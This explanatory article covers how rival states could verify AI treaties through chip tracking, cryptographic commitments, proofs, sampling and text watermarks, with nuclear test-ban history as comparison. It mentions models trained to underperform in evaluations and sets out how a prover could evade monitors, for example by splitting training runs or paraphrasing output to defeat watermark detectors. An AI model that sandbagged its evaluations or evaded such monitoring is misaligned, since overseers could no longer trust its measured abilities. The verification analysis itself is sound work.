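# Watermarks and cryptographic proofs for verifying AI treaties

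## What a treaty verifier has to find out

Verifying an international agreement means finding out whether the states that signed it are keeping it. Inspectors have done this for nuclear weapons, missiles and chemical plants for decades. Verification for artificial intelligence is new and exists mostly as proposals for how rival powers could limit the training or use of AI and check each other's conduct. The tools researchers have proposed include watermarks and cryptographic proofs. Watermarks are hidden statistical patterns that a developer puts into AI output with a secret key, so that someone with a key can recognise the output later. Cryptographic proofs, above all zero-knowledge proofs, let one party convince another that a computation ran as claimed while revealing nothing else. Both appeal because a state might use them to show that it is complying without handing over its models,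 data or military secrets.

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well on its training data. Inference is running a finished model to get an answer. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words.

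### From a rule to a judgement

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification broadly, as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. It calls the state whose conduct is in question the prover and the state that checks it the verifier. In a treaty between equals, each side is usually both. The verifier can do some checking without the prover's help, using satellite photographs of a data centre or reports from spies. But outsiders mostly can't see what the chips inside are computing, so Harack and colleagues see more promise in cooperative verification, where the prover actively supplies evidence.

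The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a good model of this process. It banned a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. Inspectors could not check a rule that broad directly, so the negotiators worked with narrower claims. One was that no canister leaving the missile factory at Votkinsk held an SS-20 instead of the permitted SS-25, which looked much like it from outside. American inspectors lived at the factory gate and could X-ray the canisters for evidence. The US government then had to judge whether the Soviet Union was complying. Such a judgement can wrongly accuse an honest state or wrongly clear a cheat, and some rate of each error is unavoidable in any real treaty.

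Without the claims and the evidence, there may be no treaty. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would do better by cooperating but neither dares to do so alone. They credit new methods of checking missiles with making the 1987 treaty possible. For AI, much of the difficulty lies in turning a rule into a claim that can be checked. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims before it discusses ways of checking them.

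### Two promises and the claims inside them

Suppose two rival states, A and B, sign a short treaty. Each promises to declare every training run that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to deploy only models that a joint inspectorate has evaluated for dangerous abilities. The threshold is arbitrary but realistic. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds to reach it, so A would need about 29,000 such chips to reach it in 100 days. A could house them in one large, conspicuous building, or in ten much less conspicuous ones with about 2,900 chips each.

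Let A be the prover and B the verifier. The two promises take up one sentence of treaty text but break down into at least eight claims.

| Promise | Claim that B must check | How A could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large training runs | A has listed all its AI chips | It keeps chips in an undisclosed data centre |
| | The listed chips did only the work in A's logs | It logs training as inference |
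| | Each run used the compute that A reported | It reports 3 × 10²⁶ operations as 9 × 10²⁵ |
| | No group of small runs amounts to one large run | It trains one model in stages or across ten sites |
| Deploy only evaluated models | The inspectorate tested the model that A means to deploy | It submits a weaker one |
| | The test measured what the model can do | It trains the model to underperform in tests |
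| | Each deployed copy has the weights that passed | It trains the model further after the test |
| | A deploys no other models | It runs a secret one on a military network |

MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart groups much the same questions under three goals: knowing where the chips are, knowing that they are not doing large-scale training, and certifying evaluations. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that believes powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and it wants an international halt.)

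Some of these claims concern something B can point to, such as a particular run, file of weights or test. Others are claims that something does not exist. Even if A proves everything about its declared data centres, it could still have an undeclared one. Harack and colleagues describe an asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims. A cryptographic proof is evidence about a computation that A has chosen to show, so claims about absence need other support, such as records of chip sales. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres because few firms can make advanced AI chips.

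For the evaluation promise, the treaty has to define how much change to a model makes it a new one. Comparing files shows whether two sets of weights are identical, but A will want to patch its deployed models, and even the smallest update changes the file. The promise also depends on good tests. B would learn very little from a bad test, even with flawless proof that the inspectorate ran it on the right model, and MIRI judges that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them.

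### Why A cannot simply open its files

The obvious remedy is openness. If A published its weights, its data and its logs, B could check most of the table by itself.

But anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model, or train it further for another purpose, without paying for the original training. If A handed over the weights, it would give its rival the asset they are competing over, and if it published them, it would give that asset to criminal groups as well. Training data can contain personal records and trade secrets. Disclosing logs of military inference would be worse still, since the questions an army asks a model reveal what it is looking for and where. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for such purposes, and that future treaties may have to cover those uses. They use the term "transparency-security tradeoff" for the resulting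 conflict, in which a state believes that the disclosure that would demonstrate its compliance would also make it less safe.

B therefore needs evidence that settles the claim and discloses little else. B could monitor the chips from outside. Large training runs need heavy communication between chips and have recognisable patterns of power use, so B might tell training from inference by metering the cables, without seeing the code. MIRI describes this option but concedes that a prover who knows what is being measured can change the pattern, and that better methods of distributed training will make this easier. B could also have a fraction of A's logged work rerun on hardware that both sides trust. This gives stronger evidence, but somebody has to build that hardware. A will suspect that a machine from B secretly sends A's data to B, and B will suspect that a machine from A reports whatever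 A wants.

Openness would also not be enough, because a state that published every model it admitted to having would still not have shown that it had no others.

### The state as adversary

In treaty verification the attacker owns the building where the chips are kept, whereas most security engineering assumes an attacker outside it. A has its chips under its own guard for years, and can open them, cool them, probe them and rewrite their software. It employs experts as good as those who designed the checks. It can order its companies to cooperate and their staff to keep quiet. MIRI remarks that companies under domestic regulation tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law, so a method that works well enough for a national regulator may fail between states. It gives the example of a chip that reports its own location. MIRI says present chip security would not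 stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the chip's secret key and faking the report.

If B watches only the largest data centres, A has a reason to spread its training over small ones, and Harack and colleagues assume it could do so with little loss of efficiency. They also assume rapid progress in algorithms, which would let A get the same abilities from less compute. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then cover fewer of the training runs that produce those abilities each year, even if nobody cheated.

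A cheats if it expects to get away with it, but it is not reckless. Let G be what A gains from a breach that nobody notices, L what it loses if B exposes the breach, and p the chance of exposure as A sees it. A gains on average from cheating only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, so B deters A once p exceeds G / (G + L). If A would lose four times as much from exposure as it would gain from success, any chance of exposure above 20% is enough. If success would bring a decisive military lead and exposure only verbal condemnation, so that G is ten times L, the chance has to be above 90%. How good B's evidence must be therefore depends on the stakes and the penalties, which cryptography does not determine.

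B deserves suspicion as well. It would welcome an inspection that leaked A's weights, and in a crisis it might falsely claim to have found a breach. A good scheme protects A from this, ideally by producing evidence that third states can check themselves.

### The basic tools

Nearly all the schemes for checking A's claims use the same few cryptographic parts.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A file of model weights that fills a rack of disks also has a 64-character hash, and changing one weight produces a very different hash. If the inspectorate records the hash of the model it tested, it can later hash the file on a deployed server and check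 whether the two hashes match.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Suppose A must fix the compute figure for a run now but wants to keep it secret until the year-end inspection. If A published a hash of the figure alone, B could hash every plausible figure until one matched. So A attaches a long random string to the figure, hashes the two together and publishes the result. B cannot guess the random string, so the hash doesn't reveal the figure. At the end of the year A reveals both, and B recomputes the hash and checks it against the published one. If A had changed the figure, the hashes would not match. A can commit to a whole set of weights in the same way. A commitment does not guarantee that the information was true when A committed to it.

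To sign messages digitally, a party makes a pair of keys, which are mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the secret key and publishes the public key. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. To sign the message 4, A computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. B checks the signature by computing 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves 4, the message. Factoring 33 into 3 × 11 is easy, and it lets a forger work out the secret key. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no published method can factor in a practical amount of time on ordinary computers. A signature ties a message to a key, so A cannot later disown a declaration, but it does not show that the declaration is true. If somebody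 else has a copy of the secret key, the signature also no longer shows that A made it.

The last part is the random challenge, a question that the prover cannot foresee. Suppose a chip in A's data centre answers a daily check with the signed message "all in order". A could record the message once, move the chip to a secret site and replay the recording every day. If B sends a fresh random number each day and the chip must sign that too, an old recording will fail the check. Random challenges also save work by letting B check only a sample. For example, A might commit to 1,000 segments of its training log, after which B picks 20 at random to check. If 50 of the segments are false, A escapes detection only about one time in three, and B can lower those odds by checking more. A must commit before it learns which segments B will pick, because otherwise it could make just those 20 accurate.

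### What states have agreed by late 2026

None of these tools is in use between states, and the current AI agreements contain little for them to verify. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would also use the dialogue to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. She classes them as confidence-building measures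 (voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other) rather than arms control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, however much AI takes part in the decision. The Reuters account in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no means of checking this.

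Multilateral talks have not gone further. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it relies on their own reports and excludes national defence. On 21 November 2026 the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on treaty negotiations over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The convention requires consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate".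 A group of government experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide on its legal force afterwards, so there are no agreed terms to verify yet.

The Shenzhen promise would be hard to check even with a willing partner. The claim would have to be something like "an officer approved each major operation", and the evidence would be inside military command systems, which are among the last places a state would let outsiders inspect. An officer's digital signature on each order would show only that somebody used the officer's key, not that anyone had weighed the decision. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious effort. They are much more hopeful about rules on computation in data centres, the kind that A and B have signed, which they rate as not verifiable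 today but verifiable after the same five years.

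## Statistical guarantees and cryptographic guarantees

Some of B's evidence will be wrong whatever rules A and B agree on, and how often depends on the tool. Watermark detectors and spot checks have error rates large enough to matter. Cryptographic proofs have errors so rare that nobody should ever see one, but only under conditions that B cannot confirm by measurement.

A statistical guarantee bounds the error rate if the data follow an assumed distribution. For example, the claim "This detector flags at most 1% of texts written by people" is true if the tested texts resemble those used to calibrate the detector. A cryptographic guarantee bounds the chance that any cheater with feasible computing power will succeed. It depends on a hardness assumption, which is an unproved belief that solving a certain mathematical problem takes an infeasible amount of computing. It also depends on engineers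 having built the system correctly.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose B tests a million texts from A's public services for signs of a model that the inspectorate never approved, and 1,000 of them come from such a model. B's test flags 99% of those 1,000 texts (its detection rate) and 1% of the others (its false-positive rate). B gets 990 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are correct.

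The test is good, but violations are rare. The base rate, which is the share of real cases in the population, is 0.1% here. If it were 10%, about 92% of the same test's alarms would be correct. If A were entirely honest, B would get 10,000 alarms, all false.

If B used a stricter test that cut the false-positive rate to 0.01% without lowering the detection rate, about 91% of alarms would be right. Running a second, equally accurate test on the flagged texts would give nearly the same result, provided the two tests made their mistakes independently. That is a strong assumption, because legal boilerplate that triggers a false alarm in one detector may well trigger one in another.

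These figures also assume that the texts still resemble those used to measure the rates. If A's texts are more formulaic than the calibration set and the true false-positive rate is 3%, the share of correct alarms falls to about 3%. A can also deliberately change its behaviour, for instance by paraphrasing its output. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) raised this problem during US negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and one proposal was to discount tremors in places where testing would be difficult. The Joint Chiefs objected that treating Arctic tremors as above suspicion would invite Moscow to test there.

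### What a sample catches

In random sampling, B supplies the randomness. Suppose A has committed to a log of a million records of what its chips did, and 1% of them are false. B draws 300 at random and checks them. Each draw has a 0.99 chance of picking a true record, so the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and B catches A about 95% of the time. In general, if a share f of the records is false and B checks n of them, B finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. This probability doesn't depend on where in the log A puts the false records.

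The length of the log hardly affects B's chance of catching A either, but the share of false records has a large effect. If A can get what it wants by falsifying 0.1% of the records, B has only a 26% chance of catching it with 300 checks and needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%. If A needs only one false record in the million, 300 checks give B a 0.03% chance of finding it. A will therefore falsify as few records as possible, so B should insist on record-keeping in which any breach worth committing requires many false records. B must also be able to recognise a false record. If its check misses half of them, the 95% drops to 78%.

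*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that checks whether a server ran the right model by sampling a few random paths through the model's calculation instead of proving every step. This cuts the time to produce the evidence from minutes to milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee against cheating.

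### A soundness error of 2⁻¹²⁸

The corresponding figure for a cryptographic proof is its soundness error, the greatest chance that a cheating prover gets a false statement accepted. A common target is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. With that chance on each attempt, a cheater who had made a billion attempts every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 billion of ever succeeding.

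The 128 is the security parameter, which ZKProof's *ZkpComRef 0.3*, a reference document for people who build zero-knowledge proofs, defines as a positive integer that indicates the desired level of security. Most constructions have two security parameters. The computational parameter measures how much work a cheater would need to do. At 128, this is roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take the 29,000 chips that A needs for a treaty-sized training run more than 900 billion years. The statistical parameter measures the chance that a cheater succeeds by luck, regardless of its computing power. Designers can set it lower, at 40 for example, if the cheater gets only one live attempt, because 2⁻⁴⁰ is about one in a trillion.

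Sampling can also make the probability of error tiny. If 1% of records are false, about 8,800 random checks reduce the chance of missing all the false ones to 2⁻¹²⁸. Some proof systems use this by encoding the computation so that a single false step corrupts a large share of the encoding, and then sampling the encoding.

But the 2⁻¹²⁸ figure covers only the mathematics. If the checking software has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a bug that A can exploit, B's risk of accepting a false proof is about one in 1,000, and a larger security parameter would not reduce it.

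### "Statistically sound" is the stronger claim

Cryptographers use the word "statistical" in a way that easily misleads newcomers. They call a proof system statistically sound if even a cheater with unlimited computing power has only a negligible chance of passing off a false statement. Computational soundness is weaker because it protects only against cheaters with limited computing power. Theorists reserve the word "proof" for statistically sound systems and call computationally sound ones "arguments", but ZKProof and most engineers use "proof" for both.

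One way to check a deployed file is to compare its SHA-256 hash with the tested model's. Other files with the same hash must exist, because there are only 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes and far more possible files. The check is computationally sound because A doesn't have enough computing power to find one.

Fingerprinting, an early example of the power of randomness in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022), is statistically sound. The inspectorate treats the weights as a list of numbers a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. It picks a secret random number r smaller than a large prime p, computes a₁r + a₂r² + … + aₙrⁿ, divides by p and keeps the remainder. For example, if p = 101, r = 10 and the file contains 3, 1 and 4, the sum is 30 + 100 + 4,000 = 4,130 and the remainder is 90. If A changes the 4 to a 5, the sum is 5,130 and the remainder is 80, so the inspectorate detects the change. Two different files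 of n numbers have the same remainder for at most n of the p possible values of r. Since A doesn't know r, its chance of getting an altered file past the inspectorate is at most n/p, however powerful its computers are. For a trillion weights and a 51-digit prime, this is about 2⁻¹²⁸. Because r must stay secret, the inspectorate cannot let third states repeat the check, whereas anybody can recompute a hash.

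B wants short proofs about enormous computations, but it almost certainly cannot get them with statistical soundness. According to *The Hunting of the Snark* (2014), a statistically sound system that let B do much less work than checking the full evidence directly would have consequences that complexity theorists consider unlikely. B can get short proofs with computational soundness, which can save a great deal of work but relies on a hardness assumption.

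### How each guarantee fails

| | Test on content, such as a watermark detector | Random sample of committed records | Short cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B assumes | The texts resemble those used for calibration | A could not foresee the draw, and B can recognise a false record | A certain problem is hard, and the system has no exploitable flaw |
| Against whom it holds | Parties that do not adapt to the test | Any party that cannot break the commitment and must falsify many records | Any party with feasible computing power |
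| Size of error in the examples | 1% false positives, 1% missed | 5% missed | 2⁻¹²⁸ |
| If the assumption fails | Error rates drift | A escapes more often | A can pass any number of false proofs |

B may notice when a statistical test goes wrong, because the number of alarms changes and B can run the detector again on texts it knows to be innocent. If a proof system is broken, B gets no such warning, because false proofs pass the check just as true ones do. Even after accepting 1,000 proofs from A, B has learned nothing about whether A has found a way to forge them, and A would keep quiet if it had. B therefore has good reason to keep sampling and watching from outside even when it has proofs, since these methods would not all fail for the same reason.

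### The covert adversary

A 5% chance of missing a breach may be low enough if A cares about exposure, even though it is vastly higher than 2⁻¹²⁸. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) built a theory on this idea. Cryptographers had mostly designed for two types of opponent: a semi-honest party, which follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees, and a malicious party, which may do anything. Protection against malicious parties was slow and required heavy computation. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They believe this describes many commercial, political and diplomatic settings.

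Aumann and Lindell's definition centres on a number ε between 0 and 1, the deterrence factor. If a party attempts to cheat, the honest side detects it with probability at least ε. The probability has to be tied to the attempt because, in their example, a party that behaves honestly 99% of the time could not be caught in half of all runs. They also argue that ε must be explicit, since a definition that covered only parties unwilling to run any real risk would not protect against one that accepted a one-in-a-million chance of exposure.

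Accepting a modest ε makes protocols much more efficient. In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, two parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. One party prepares ℓ encrypted copies of the calculation, and the other opens all but one at random to check them. A single rigged copy goes undetected only if it is the one left unopened, which has probability 1/ℓ. To block a separate attack on the inputs, the protocol also splits each input bit into m random pieces. Together, these measures give ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2¹⁻ᵐ). With ℓ = m = 3 this is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and with ℓ = m = 10 it is about 9/10.

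Whether a given ε is enough depends on what A stands to gain and lose. An ε of 1/2 is enough if A would lose more from exposure than it would gain from a successful breach. B must also keep false accusations rare, because a state that expects punishment either way has less reason to comply.

B can also try to make exposure more damaging. A state accused of cheating will usually deny it, and in Aumann and Lindell's basic model the honest party cannot convince anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that the honest party can publish without revealing anything about its own inputs, and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that even a small deterrence factor would then be enough, because cheaters would fear public humiliation.

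Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, models a rival state in an agreement to restrain AI as a covert adversary. Cankaya is concerned about the slack in approximate checks. If B reruns a calculation and gets only roughly the same output, A can blame the difference on rounding, and B may suspect cheating without being able to show it. Requiring an exact match gives a clear pass or fail, so A can no longer blame rounding.

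The claim that states behave like covert adversaries is an assumption. Aumann and Lindell present it as plausible but do not test it against the record of treaties. It fits a government that values its reputation or fears sanctions much better than one that has already decided to leave the agreement.

### When one breach is enough

B may not survive the 5% of cases it misses. Aumann and Lindell state that their guarantee does not prevent successful cheating. If success would put A beyond punishment, exposure afterwards does A no harm and no detection rate deters it. Daley (2026) takes this possibility seriously in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI. Daley writes that if a large enough lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no incentive to take part in monitoring. There would then be no treaty to verify, so a higher detection rate would not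 help.

Short of that extreme, much depends on how many chances B gets to detect a breach before it succeeds. Suppose A needs 100 days for a secret training run, and B's daily checks each have a 5% chance of revealing it. B then has a better than even chance of discovering the run within 14 days, and a more than 99% chance over the full 100 days. These figures assume that the checks are independent. If A has found a way to hide the run from that kind of check, 100 of them are no better than one. Copying finished weights to an undeclared site might take a few hours and give B only one chance to detect it. Checks with modest detection rates are therefore much better suited to policing long training runs than to preventing the removal of a finished model.

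Nuclear inspectors work to a standard of this sort. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time to respond (Panda, 2026, *Trust, but P(verify)*). Panda and James McKeon also write that good verification includes avoiding worst-case thinking. An AI treaty could adopt a similar standard, but the amount of computing that counts as significant would shrink as algorithms improved.

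### Three inspections or seven

The acceptable risk of missing a breach is a political question, as the test-ban talks of 1963 showed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Western side wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 the Soviet Union had proposed three visits a year and the United States had suggested 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. By April 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was again offering three. In a joint letter to Khrushchev, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan attributed the gap to "two different lines of reasoning".

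To show why the two numbers mattered, the table gives the chance that at least one inspection goes to a real test if the inspectors pick among the suspicious events at random.

| Hidden tests and suspicious events in a year | 3 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 test among 60 events | 5% | 12% |
| 10 tests among 60 events | 43% | 74% |
| 1 test among 150 events | 2% | 5% |
| 10 tests among 150 events | 19% | 39% |

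The number of suspicious events mattered as much as the number of inspections, because seven inspections among 150 events do slightly worse than three among 60. American officials could not agree on the number of events. In February 1963 alone, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, put it at 40 or 50, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted about 60, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff used 150.

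Choosing the right event to inspect was only one step in discovering a violation. In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, Smith lists four probabilities that had to be multiplied together. The instruments had to detect the test, the United States had to choose it for inspection, the inspected area had to include the site, and the inspectors had to find evidence there. Using data from a Pentagon paper, Smith calculated a 1 in 100 chance of discovering a violation with five inspections a year. Under more generous assumptions, six inspections gave a 3 in 100 chance. The Pentagon paper had concluded that six to eight inspections were satisfactory. On the same day as Smith's memorandum, McNamara told Kennedy that six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963).

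Part of the disagreement was over what counted as "significant." Foster thought that the Soviet Union might conduct one test or a few without being caught, but not a series long enough to be useful, and that six inspections would be enough. The Joint Chiefs doubted that inspectors would catch even a series and had never approved fewer than 12 to 20. Smith saw that the more relaxed view was awkward, because if undetected tests could not alter the military balance, the United States didn't need inspections at all, and Moscow was right that their purpose was more political than technical.

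Khrushchev often justified a low number by saying that more than three visits would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The two sides also misunderstood each other in conversations held without an interpreter. Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Daley describes both governments' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, but Moscow's was at least as much a judgement about how much foreign access to allow.

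The two sides never resolved their difference, and Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections when the final round of talks opened in July 1963. The treaty the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them to continue testing underground.

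## How watermarks are put into AI output and detected

Software can look for AI-written text in two ways. Products such as Pangram look for habits of style, such as words a model overuses, but nobody can calculate in advance how often human writing will share them. A watermark detector looks for a pattern that the developer planted with a secret key. The developer knows how the pattern arises, so it can estimate how often text from other sources will match it by chance. B could use watermarks to recognise output from A's models if A's companies added them and gave B a way to check for them.

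### Replacing the dice

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a small program called the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and", after which the model might assign "overcast" a probability of 70% and "grey" 30%. The sampler normally uses a random number generator to choose between them.

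A watermarking sampler uses pseudorandom numbers instead of random ones. It computes them by applying a pseudorandom function to the secret key and the last few tokens. The same inputs always give the same numbers, but without the key nobody can feasibly tell them from random ones. The detector usually needs only the text and the key. It recomputes the numbers at each position and tests whether the tokens agree with them more than expected by chance. Because the numbers depend only on nearby tokens, the detector can start in the middle of a document, and changing a word affects only a few positions. If the sampler uses the last three tokens, replacing one token affects at most four positions, its own and the next three.

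### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes the simplest way to steer the choice of token. At each position, the pseudorandom numbers divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The sampler adds a fixed amount δ to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of a green choice by e^δ. If the green tokens had half of the probability, a δ of 0.62 raises their odds from 1 to about 1.86 and their share to 65%.

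The detector counts green tokens. Text written without the key should contain a share γ of them, where γ is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list. If G of the T tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half of the vocabulary is green at each position, and the detector counts 130 green tokens, compared with an average of 100 for unmarked text. Then z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high a little more than once in 100,000 times. A text of 50 tokens with nearly the same green share, 33 of 50, is much weaker evidence, because about one unmarked text in 60 would have at least that many green tokens. With a constant green share, z grows with the square root of the length, so making the text four times as long doubles z.

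The calculation treats each position as an independent coin toss. Positions are not independent when a text repeats a phrase, because the same preceding tokens produce the same green list. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts each combination of context and token only once when testing this scheme.

Green lists reduce the quality of the text because they change the model's probabilities. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the loss as modest but measurable. Companies that sell access to models have mostly chosen schemes that avoid it.

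### Gumbel-max sampling

Scott Aaronson, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed such a scheme in 2022, using Gumbel-max sampling. Each candidate token gets a pseudorandom number R between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token with the largest value of R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability under the model. For example, if "overcast" (70%) gets 0.5 and "grey" (30%) gets 0.9, the values are 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37 and 0.9^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.70, so the sampler picks "grey".

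Over many keys, the model still writes "overcast" exactly 70% of the time. This is because each token's −ln(R)/p behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens at rate p, and the token with the largest R^(1/p) has the shortest wait. When the rates of several independent events add up to 1, as the tokens' probabilities do, each event happens first with probability equal to its rate. Researchers call schemes with this property distortion-free.

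The detector gives each token a score of −ln(1 − R), which is high when R is close to 1. Tokens in unmarked text score 1 on average, and the total for 200 tokens exceeds about 234 only 1% of the time. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have large R. If the model always chose between two equally likely tokens, the average score would be 1.5 and the expected total for 200 tokens would be 300.

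But the key and the context now determine the token completely, so a user who repeats a question gets the same answer. Meta's TextSeal switches at random between two keys to restore some variety. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that merges the keys' numbers and adds fresh random noise, so that the keys influence the choice of token without fully determining it.

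### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a small knockout tournament. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats. The key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom value, called a g-value, for each candidate in each round. The candidate with the higher g-value advances, with ties broken at random, and the winner of the final round becomes the next token.

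For example, suppose the candidates are "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "windy", and every g-value is 0 or 1. In the first round, "overcast" has 0 while "grey" and "windy" have 1, so they go through. In the second round, "grey" has 1 and "windy" has 0, so the sampler outputs "grey".

In its simplest form, the detector averages the g-values of the tokens in the text. The average in unmarked text is 0.5. In a single round between two different tokens, the winner has a g-value of 1 three times out of four, because it has 0 only if both candidates do. If both candidates are the same token, the round has no effect. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, two draws differ 42% of the time, so the expected average after one round is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.42 ≈ 0.61, and more rounds add more evidence.

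Google tested the scheme on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version on two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that the watermark changed the measured quality of prose no more than a different random seed did.

### textGrain's entropy budget

OpenAI announced its own scheme, textGrain, in October 2026. It limits how much of the entropy in the model's token choices the key may use up. Entropy measures, in bits, how free those choices are. An even choice between two tokens has 1 bit of entropy, while a choice where one of the two has a 99% chance has only 0.08 bits.

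Li Xiang, the first author of the technical report, explained the idea with an example in 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带"暗号"*, a Chinese newspaper report. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the words remain equally likely, but under any given key one is more likely than the other. A 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits of entropy, so the key has used about 12% of the original bit, whereas Gumbel-max would have used all of it.

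The full scheme, described in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026), does this for a whole vocabulary. It uses the key to sort the tokens into blocks and fill a table with random numbers, with one row per block and several columns. An optimisation step then finds the probabilities that best match the table within the entropy budget, while keeping each block's average probability over the columns equal to the model's own. To generate a token, the scheme uses the key to pick a column, then fresh random numbers to pick a block using that column's probabilities and a token within that block. The detector rebuilds the table and adds up scores as in Gumbel-max.

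Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, with a target false-positive rate of 1%.

Sander and colleagues compared several schemes on 200-token answers from the same open-weight model, holding the variety of the answers constant. They also tested the schemes with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and replaces the first one it rejects. These replacement tokens made up about a third of the text in the experiments, and in most schemes they lose the mark or carry it under a different key.

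| Scheme | Answers detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate | With speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

Meta's researchers were testing their own product, and textGrain does better (84%) with the method its designers recommend for speculative decoding, though this slows the model slightly. Still, the difference between the columns is large. A detection rate measured in a laboratory may not apply to a service that generates text differently.

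### Why code carries little signal

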